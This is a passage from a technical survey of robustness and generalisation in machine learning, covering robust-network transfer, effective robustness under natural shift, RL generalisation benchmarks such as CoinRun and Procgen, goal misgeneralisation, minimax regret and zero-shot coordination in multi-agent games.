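A network that loses accuracy on its original task may still be a better starting point for another. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained standard and robust networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and moved them to 12 other classification tasks. In one set of experiments, they kept the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its final internal features. In the other, they retrained the whole network. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

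| New task | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | Full retraining: standard | Full retraining: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |

With fixed features, the robust networks did better on all 12 tasks, though by less than a quarter of a percentage point on three. Their advantage was much smaller with full retraining, which lets the networks adjust more. They were then ahead on nine tasks, level on one and slightly behind on two.

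The robust networks were much less accurate on ImageNet itself. With one architecture, robust training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after retraining from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among equally robust networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, even though robust training tends to lower accuracy.

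The experimenters chose the best attack size for each task on separate training runs, which avoids rewarding lucky results, but a user would have to repeat the search. The best size was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and about a tenth as large for most other tasks. CIFAR images are small, so enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block, and a network that ignores fine detail loses little. When they shrank the images in every task to CIFAR size before enlarging them, the accuracy curves for the tasks became much more alike. Low resolution may therefore explain much of the large gains on CIFAR.

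### Natural shifts and effective robustness

Most deployed classifiers face new cameras, places and photographic styles more often than attackers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including new, unaltered photographs. Networks generally lost accuracy on new collections, but those with higher accuracy on the original ImageNet test set also did better on the new collections. On a new test set built in the same way as ImageNet's, original accuracy explained almost all the variation in accuracy between standard networks.

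This makes accuracy under shift a poor measure of robustness by itself. In one of Taori and colleagues' examples, network A falls from 80% to 75% and network B from 90% to 76%. B is ahead on the shifted images, but its lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general. They therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy of network f, acc₂ is its accuracy after the shift, and β predicts acc₂ from acc₁ using standard networks. Suppose standard networks with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 68% after the shift, and those with 90% usually score 79%. A then has an effective robustness of 7 points and B of −3.

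A method can raise ρ while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy, so a network with positive ρ is not necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes in a given network. In a test that scored the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarial training lowered one common architecture's accuracy on this test, giving it a relative robustness of −8.5 points. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "relative robustness" to mean accuracy under imperfect inputs, rather than a change in accuracy.

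Most methods designed for artificial disturbances gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it did not always work. Under the dataset shifts, effective robustness was 1.5 points for a network trained on a billion Instagram images and −0.23 points for one trained on 300 million other images.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours. After a suitable rescaling, ordinary accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on one new version of CIFAR-10 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing the training set size or training time moved a model along the line relating the two accuracies, but not above it. This relationship is much tighter than Ben-David and colleagues'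 bound requires.

The pattern did not hold for tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data, where models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such cases: ordinary accuracy often relies on shortcuts that work in one environment and fail in another, and methods that discourage shortcuts often lower ordinary accuracy.

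Whether robustness and accuracy conflict therefore depends partly on the type of disturbance. They usually rose together under the natural shifts that Miller and colleagues studied, but adversarial training increased robustness and reduced accuracy. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) adds that they are likely to go together when robustness means tolerance of wrong labels in the training data.

### Measuring stability without accuracy

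Effective robustness corrects for ordinary accuracy but is still a difference between two accuracy scores. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure because it measures whether answers are right, while robustness concerns whether they stay the same. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right both before and after a shift. It may have misclassified the same 20 images each time, or a different 20 after the shift. In the second case, 40 of its answers have changed but its accuracy is the same.

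Their alternative, posterior agreement, compares the probabilities a classifier gives each label before and after the shift. For each pair of inputs, it multiplies the two probabilities for every label and adds up the products. If a two-class model gives the label "cat" a probability of 90% both times, the sum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If that probability falls to 10% after the shift, the sum is 0.18. The measure combines the logarithms of these sums over all pairs, after adjusting how sharply the model's scores turn into probabilities. It doesn't require correct labels, and in Carvalho and colleagues' tests it distinguished between models better than accuracy did.

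In *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties. They accept that a classifier that calls everything a cat is robust, because its answer never changes. They also prove a link between the two properties. For example, if a classifier is right on 90% of ordinary inputs, and a disturbance changes the correct label in at most 1% of cases and the classifier's answer in at most 5%, then its accuracy on disturbed inputs is at least 90 − 1 − 5 = 84%.

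*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) notes that if a model keeps its answer less than half the time under disturbance, higher ordinary accuracy can lower its accuracy under that disturbance. For example, suppose a two-class model keeps 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With 90% ordinary accuracy, it is right after the disturbance in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. With 60% ordinary accuracy, it is right in 48%, because more of its mistakes become correct answers.

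## Single-agent reinforcement learning since 2018: unseen environments

Researchers routinely test image classifiers on images not used in training. In reinforcement learning, researchers long trained and tested agents on the same standard benchmarks, Atari video games and simulated robots. Kirk and colleagues explain that "generalisation" then meant coping with unfamiliar states of a single environment. But a policy can score well in a fixed game by memorising a sequence of moves, and testing it in the same game doesn't reveal this.

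### CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple game called CoinRun to measure the difference. A program generates each level from a number called the seed. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and obstacles in between kill the character on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

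Some agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. All trained for 256 million steps and were then tested, without further training, on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small: training | Small: new levels | Deeper: training | Deeper: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
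| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost every level they had trained on but only two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to bring the difference between its success rates on training and new levels below two percentage points. Other games required more levels. In a maze game, agents solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000, 87% after 16,000 and 99% after 128,000.

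In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score, because the network has more to fit. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, but rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help on others.

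They also trained agents on 500 levels with several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, switching off parts of the network at random and covering parts of the image. Researchers had rarely used these in reinforcement learning, presumably because they have no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. All of them helped, but making the agent's behaviour more random during training helped more than any of them.

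Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In one experiment, the agents trained on levels in a fixed order, much as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the experimenters shuffled the order, the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

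### Zero-shot policy transfer

Kirk and colleagues' survey formally describes such tests using contextual Markov decision processes. In a contextual Markov decision process, each state has two parts: an ordinary state, which changes as the agent acts, and a context c, which stays fixed for the whole run. The context can determine the starting position, the physics, the reward and what the agent observes. In Procgen, the context is the seed. A distribution p(c) gives the probability of each context, and the policy may or may not observe c.

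The experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. Let R(π, C) be the expected return of policy π, averaged over the contexts in a set C. The algorithm may collect a limited amount of experience in the training contexts, and must then produce a policy that makes R(π, C_test) as high as possible. In this notation, the generalisation gap is

R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

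In the easier version of Procgen, C_train is a fixed set of 200 seeds, C_test is all seeds, and the algorithm trains on 25 million steps of experience.

Kirk and colleagues call this problem "zero-shot policy transfer", so the formal name for a test of generalisation contains the word "transfer". Taylor and Stone's measures of transfer compare the policy with a learner that starts from nothing, but the score in this test does not. The raw score can be much larger than the gain over a baseline. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, the maximum return is 10, but a policy trained without seeing the screen gets about 5, so a return of 8 on new levels is only about 3 more than a blind policy achieves. Kirk and colleagues separate their subject from transfer learning, which usually allows extra training in the new environment. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses a name that contains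 neither "generalisation" nor "transfer", and covers new tasks as well as new domains, in each case without practice.

The gap between training and test scores can also be misleading. A random policy can have a gap of about zero, and so can a mediocre one if the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels. In CoinRun, a small network trained on 16,000 levels had a gap of 1.7 points and solved 87.6% of the new levels, while a deeper network trained on 2,000 levels had a gap of 6.9 points but solved 90.9%. In some Procgen games, the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both training and test levels.

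Kirk and colleagues also warn that the word "generalisation" covers many problems, since each choice of contexts, training set and test set defines a different one. They doubt that any method could improve performance on all of them, because a change that helps in some settings may do harm in others. For example, a robot trained on floors with friction between 0.4 and 0.8 might be tested at 0.6 or at 1.2. Both floors would be new to the robot, but success at 0.6 is weak evidence that it would succeed at 1.2.

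Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study another problem in this class: a policy trains on nearby goals and must then reach distant ones. They prove that if a policy based on a suitable measure of distance is optimal for all sufficiently close pairs of start and goal, it is optimal for every pair, because it heads for a distant goal as it would for a waypoint on the route. The proof requires the nearby pairs to cover the whole environment, so it does not extend to unfamiliar rooms. An agent could reach distant goals and still fail on a new Procgen level, or the reverse.

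Seeds also make it hard to tell what caused a failure, because two Procgen levels may differ in layout, enemies and background at once. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks that combine random generation with features that experimenters can vary one at a time.

### Average, worst case and regret

The same formalism covers robustness. Domain randomisation aims for the highest average return over contexts. Robust reinforcement learning aims for the highest return in the worst context, as in a robust Markov decision process. A third criterion, minimax regret, goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. The regret of a policy in context c is its shortfall from the best return that any policy could achieve there:

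regret(π, c) = max over π′ of R(π′, c) − R(π, c).

The designer then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a warehouse manager has three policies to choose from and knows how much a policy built for each condition alone could earn.

| | Clear aisles (0.80) | Crowded aisles (0.15) | Power cut (0.05) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 100 | 70 | 10 | – | – | – |
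| Policy A | 100 | 20 | 0 | **83.0** | 0 | 50 |
| Policy B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 43.3 | **10** | 55 |
| Policy C | 85 | 60 | 2 | 77.1 | 2 | **15** |

Domain randomisation favours A, robust reinforcement learning B and minimax regret C. No policy can earn more than 10 in a power cut, so the worst-case criterion ranks B equal to any policy that earns 10 there and at least 10 elsewhere, however much B gives up in clear aisles. Under minimax regret, a loss of 10 in a power cut is less serious than a loss of 50 in a crowded aisle. But C guarantees a return of only 2, so a manager penalised for any return below 5 should choose B.

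Regret is hard to calculate because designers rarely know the best achievable return. *PAIRED*, the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), estimates it with a second agent. An adversary builds environments in which the second agent outperforms the agent in training. An adversary rewarded only for low returns could build a maze with no way out. Such a maze has zero regret because no agent can solve it, so PAIRED's adversary earns more reward from mazes that are difficult but solvable. Agents trained this way did better in new, challenging environments than agents trained with domain randomisation or against a worst-case adversary.

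On this account, robustness is a kind of generalisation. Kirk and colleagues treat robust reinforcement learning as one sub-problem within their class, and Myers and colleagues say it measures "a worst-case notion of generalization". Robustness and generalisation then differ only in how the scores from different contexts are combined. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, let the scoring rule itself vary. They train policies against the worst measure of success in an uncertainty set, because the measure used at deployment may differ from the one used in training.

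### Why a zero-shot policy may need to adapt

In supervised learning, fitting a large enough training set well usually leads to good predictions on new cases from the same distribution. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed that the equivalent approach in reinforcement learning can fail even when the training and test levels come from the same distribution.

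In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where they are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the better policy in all of them, and ordinary training discourages looking through the windows. But if the robot reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better in new zoos.

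The map contains all the information that the robot needs. What the robot lacks is certainty about how to read it, and Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a hidden part of the environment. Let D be everything the agent has experienced in training. Many environments are consistent with D, and Bayes' rule gives each of them a probability. Ghosh and colleagues define a new problem, the epistemic partially observable Markov decision process. At the start of each run, chance picks one of these environments according to its probability, and the agent has to act in it without knowing which one it is. If the initial probabilities were right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time:

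expected test return of π = average of R(π, M) over environments M, given D.

The best policy for a problem with hidden information usually needs memory, because earlier events in a run are evidence about what is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and loses one point for each wrong guess until it names the item correctly. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer to each picture, which is perfect on training pictures. But when the agent misjudged a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer until the run ended.

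Suppose only two labels are possible for a new picture, and the agent should consider one of them 80% likely. Three policies then have these expected results, if a run stops after 100 wrong guesses:

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always give the likelier label | 20 |
| No memory: choose the likelier label two thirds of the time | 0.8 |
| With memory: try the likelier label, then the other | 0.2 |

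The two thirds comes from a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derive for policies without memory, under which the agent chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. Here √0.8 is twice √0.2, so the probabilities are two thirds and one third. On training pictures the agent is certain of the label, so all three policies do equally well and training does not favour the third.

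The third policy adapts during a run without changing its parameters. It still counts as zero-shot, because Kirk and colleagues' definition prohibits training on the test levels but allows a policy to use its history. Grand-Clément's example with two possible worlds, in which a policy with memory beat every policy without memory, has the same structure. A "no adaptation" test that also removed the policy's memory would be much harder.

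Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a policy that is optimal in one, or even many, of the environments consistent with training can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy for the epistemic problem. Adding randomness to a policy does not solve this in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent in a maze should walk straight to the exit if it recognises the layout, and explore only if it does not. This may be why random behaviour helped in CoinRun, though Cobbe and colleagues expected its effect to vary between games.

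To approximate the epistemic problem, Ghosh and colleagues developed LEEP, which trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy can still choose an action if any of the four favours it. With 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and equalled it in the fourth. With only 50 mazes, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, and LEEP avoided this. But the combined policy has no memory, so these results are evidence for hedging between actions rather than for adapting during a run. LEEP also represents the agent's uncertainty with only four samples, which Ghosh and colleagues call a crude approximation.

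### Skill that carries over without the goal

In the original CoinRun game, the only coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that had learned to run right and one that had learned to collect coins would get the same score on both old and new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) told the two apart by training agents on the usual levels and then testing them with the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

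Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns a low reward in a new environment because it competently pursues a different goal. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. In the formal definition, an observer compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a rule that does not optimise anything. The agent has misgeneralised if its return is low and the first explanation fits better on average. The result depends partly on which goals and rules the observer considers plausible beforehand.

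Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games:

- A mouse that always found cheese in the top right corner of training mazes went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

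The yellow line example shows that the reward alone may not determine which behaviour is correct. The object in training was always both yellow and a line, so nothing there favoured shape over colour, and choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

More varied training can resolve this ambiguity if it varies the relevant feature. Procgen's levels already had different layouts and obstacles, but this variation did not teach the agents to look for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The mouse needed more variation, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in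 quite a large region.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one. An agent that gets stuck can cause accidents, but one that pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach much worse outcomes. Neither a low test score nor the generalisation gap shows which failure occurred.

### Minimax regret against the wrong goal

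In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked which of the scoring rules would discourage the wrong goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly but earn much less than the best possible return. For a mouse that has learned to go to the corner, a distinguishing level is a maze with the cheese somewhere else.

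Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and is otherwise perfect, loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so an algorithm that gets within 0.02 of the best average return may well produce this mouse. If every deployment level is distinguishing, its average loss could be as high as 1. Under minimax regret, an adversary can choose only distinguishing levels, however rare they are in training, so the mouse's regret could also be as high as 1.

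Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both halves of this argument. If the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the permitted error ε, some policy that nearly maximises the average pursues the wrong goal at deployment. But any policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret loses at most ε under every distribution of levels in the set. This guarantee is so strong because the policy in the theorem can observe the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal in every level. If part of the level is hidden, even the best policy may have unavoidable regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

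The theorem also assumes that the adversary can use any level and that the reward is correct in each one. The first assumption doesn't hold for Ghosh and colleagues' robot, which could train only in certain zoos. If it could train in all of them, it could learn to read every map and would not need to look through a window.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested current methods on three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They compared domain randomisation with two methods that look for high-regret levels. The first, PLR⊥, stores and reuses the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short. The second, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels.

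In two of the games, agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, where the mouse could confuse the cheese with a dish, 1% was enough. When the distraction was a corner, agents trained with either regret-based method learned the intended goal at 1%, and some versions of the methods worked at lower shares. The regret-based methods worked because they replayed the rare distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occurred in the training distribution.

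PLR⊥ still does badly when distinguishing levels are extremely rare, because it can replay one only after coming across it. ACCEL had the same difficulty when its changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they could, it avoided the wrong goal even if the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

The methods had a different weakness in the game with keys and chests. They estimated the best achievable return on a level from the highest return the agent had ever earned there. On levels with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the methods underestimated both the best return and the regret, and ACCEL performed worse than domain randomisation. When a separate program calculated the best return exactly, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three games at every non-zero share tested. Such a program is feasible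 for small mazes, but not for most real tasks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the worst case can also teach an agent the wrong goal if some levels give every policy a low return. The power cut in the warehouse table is such a level. The adversary can keep choosing it and never show the agent a level where pursuing the wrong goal reduces its return.

### Robustness to irrelevant features

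Some shifts change only the appearance of a task. For these, researchers have tried to prove that robustness leads to generalisation, as Xu and Mannor did for supervised learning. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a bound that does not mention robustness. Let M be the probability that a randomly drawn level belongs to the training set, and r the largest possible reward per step in absolute value. Then

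test return ≥ training return − 2r(1 − M)/(1 − γ).

The bound is correct but rarely useful. CoinRun accepts about 4.3 billion seeds, so with 500 training levels M is about one in ten million. With r = 1 and γ = 0.999, every return lies between −1,000 and 1,000. The bound subtracts nearly 2,000, so it rules out almost no test returns.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Convergence*, add robustness. They assume that all levels are the same task drawn in different styles. In any situation in the game, a policy gives each action a probability, which may depend on the style. Let 𝓡 be the largest difference that style can make to these probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. Their lower bound on test return rises as 𝓡 falls.

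The bound was not meant to be the tightest possible, and it still subtracts 2r(1 − M)/(1 − γ) even when 𝓡 is zero. The assumptions then imply that the policy earns the same return in every style, because it acts identically in each. A similar argument works for small values of 𝓡. If style changes the policy's choice with probability at most 0.001 per step, two 100-step runs with the same random draws but different styles stay identical with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the success rates in the two styles can differ by at most ten percentage points. With 𝓡 = 0.01 the limit is 63 points, so this kind of robustness guarantees little unless the policy is very stable.

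Xie and colleagues trained pairs of agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game, and penalised each agent for disagreeing with the other. The idea is that the two are unlikely to pick up the same irrelevant detail. The method improved performance on new levels in all the games. PPO did not catch up even with twice the network size, batch size and amount of experience. Xie and colleagues then passed the game images through random filters, and the paired agents changed their behaviour less than ordinary ones. That fits the theory, but Procgen levels differ in layout as well as style, so the experiments do not meet the theory's central assumption.

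The theory also assumes that someone knows which features are irrelevant. An agent that runs to the right in every style has 𝓡 = 0, and if the coin is always at the right-hand end, it can collect the coin equally well in every style. When Langosco and colleagues move the coin, the same agent runs past it, whatever the background looks like.

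## Multi-agent learning since 2019: unfamiliar partners, opponents and disturbances

A new partner or opponent has its own policy and may respond to what the agent has just done, unlike the coin that Langosco and colleagues moved in CoinRun, which stayed where they put it. For example, two delivery robots that meet head-on can pass each other if both move to their left or both move to their right. If one has learned to move left and the other to move right, they collide, even though neither has learned anything false about the floor, the shelves or its own wheels.

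J(π₁, π₂) denotes the expected return when one agent follows policy π₁ and the other follows π₂. Training usually produces the two policies together. The tests in this section keep π₁ and replace π₂, or disturb the agents' observations and actions.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build an agent that could work with teammates it had never worked with before. To compare two candidates, an evaluator samples a task, draws a competent team at random from a pool of agents, and removes one member at random. Each candidate takes the empty place in turn. After many repetitions, the candidate whose teams have the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. The result reflects average performance and applies only to that pool and that range of tasks.

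The candidate may learn about its teammates during the task, but nobody can reprogram them. A teammate may also be learning, which makes the best action harder to find. In an example from Stone and colleagues, a teacher and a learner take turns to pull the levers of a gambling machine. The teacher knows what every lever pays on average. The learner can't reach the best lever, and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid more so far. Suppose the three levers pay 10, 6 and 4 on average, and bad luck has led the learner to prefer the one that pays 4. The teacher can pull the middle lever instead of the best one, to show the learner that it pays more. The team gives up 4 on average in that round, and gains 2 in each later round if the learner switches. The demonstration is worthwhile only if more than two rounds remain, or more than that if it may fail.

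### Agents that fit only their training partners

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that agents that learn together can overfit to each other, much as a classifier overfits to its training images. They measured this with joint-policy correlation, which compares how well agents score with partners from their own training run and with partners from other runs of the same algorithm. The environment is the same in both cases, so any drop in score comes from the change of partner. Overfitting was worse when agents could see less of their surroundings. To counter it, they kept a growing collection of policies for each player and trained each new policy against a mixture of the other players' policies.

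Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, had produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker without having played them before. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained why this success might not carry over to cooperation. In one of their examples, a program chooses its moves as if the other player were perfect. In a competitive game, it chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it chooses a move that should earn both players 8 points, but they get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

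Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model of human play for an agent to practise with, and the other half to train a "proxy human" for testing. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the proxy. Training within a population of agents did not solve the problem. The agent that had practised with the human model did much better with the proxy, even though the model was crude and could get stuck walking into things.

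Poor learning was not the only cause. In two of the kitchens, a planner that computed nearly optimal plans for both cooks and replanned after every step also did far worse with the proxy than with a copy of itself, because its plans were based on a partner that moved as efficiently as it did.

The experimenters then had 60 people each play with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and roughly as well as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suspect the reason is that people adapt. In one kitchen, self-play agents stuck to a particular route to the serving counter, and people learned to keep out of the way. This would not have shown up in a test with fixed partners, because the proxy never learns. A good score with people may therefore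 partly reflect how well the people adapted.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. If they choose the same lever, they both get its reward, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels, so the players cannot agree in advance to choose one by its position.

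Agents trained by self-play learn to choose one of the levers with a reward of 1.0. Two agents trained together always choose the same lever and receive 1.0. Agents from separate training runs have probably learned to choose different levers. They match only one time in nine, so their average reward is 1/9, or about 0.11. Self-play agents never learn to choose the lever with a reward of 0.9, because another lever always gives a higher reward in training.

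Other-play changes the training objective. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1.0. The algorithm looks for the pair of policies that would

maximise the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

If both policies choose the same 1.0 lever, the relabelling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine 1.0 levers equally often, so the two match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays 0.9. If both policies choose it, they earn 0.9 under every relabelling, so other-play chooses it.

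| Pair of agents | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Self-play, trained together | 1.0 |
| Self-play, trained separately | 0.11 |
| Other-play, trained together or separately | 0.9 |
| One self-play agent and one other-play agent | 0 |

Hu and colleagues describe the method as a kind of domain randomisation, applied to the partner's habits instead of the physics. They call the resulting policies robust, although the objective is an average. They call the task zero-shot coordination because the agents cannot practise together or update their policies before they are scored.

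The last row of the table shows why the best lever depends on the partner. If a fraction q of potential partners use other-play and the rest use self-play, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9q on average and a 1.0 lever earns (1 − q)/9. An agent should therefore choose a 1.0 lever when q is below about 0.11, even though it will usually fail to match. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the lever game to separate two research problems, either of which could be meant by a claim that an agent "generalises to new partners". In ad hoc teamwork, the agent has to work with whatever partners it is given, and if they all come from self-play it should choose one of the 1.0 levers. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the partners were also designed to work with strangers, so the agent should choose the 0.9 lever.

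### Scores that look the same until the partner changes

The pattern was almost as stark in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and share information through a limited number of hints. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play can relabel them in 120 ways. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. SAD is a self-play method designed for such games, and in the "extra task" an agent predicts which of its own cards it can play or discard. The last column gives the fall in score as a share of the score with a training partner.

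| Method | With training partner | With separately trained partner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The scores with training partners are nearly identical, so they don't predict the differences in the next column. Separately trained SAD agents had developed incompatible signals. One agent would name a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner would take it as an instruction to play the second card.

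Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks of cards, tied on two and did worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained partners that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Success with such similar partners was therefore a poor predictor of success with people. Hu and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with people.

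Other-play is also flawed because, as Treutlein and colleagues pointed out, its objective may have several best solutions that do not work together. Suppose two players each choose between two identical levers in two rounds, and happen to match in the first. They can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. Relabelling the levers does not change what "repeat" and "switch" mean, so it does not favour one over the other. If one training run produces a player that repeats and another produces one that switches, the two will fail to match in the second round. Such ties may explain part of the gap of more than 8 points that remained when Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD.

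Treutlein and colleagues added a rule for breaking ties and proved that the result is optimal for a formal version of the problem. They then argued against their own formalisation, because a tie-breaking rule is an arbitrary convention and zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid those. They suggested that designers should be allowed to share high-level ideas for an algorithm, but not code, parameters or random seeds. This makes the definition less precise, because somebody has to decide what counts as a high-level idea and what counts as implementation.

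### Unfamiliar populations

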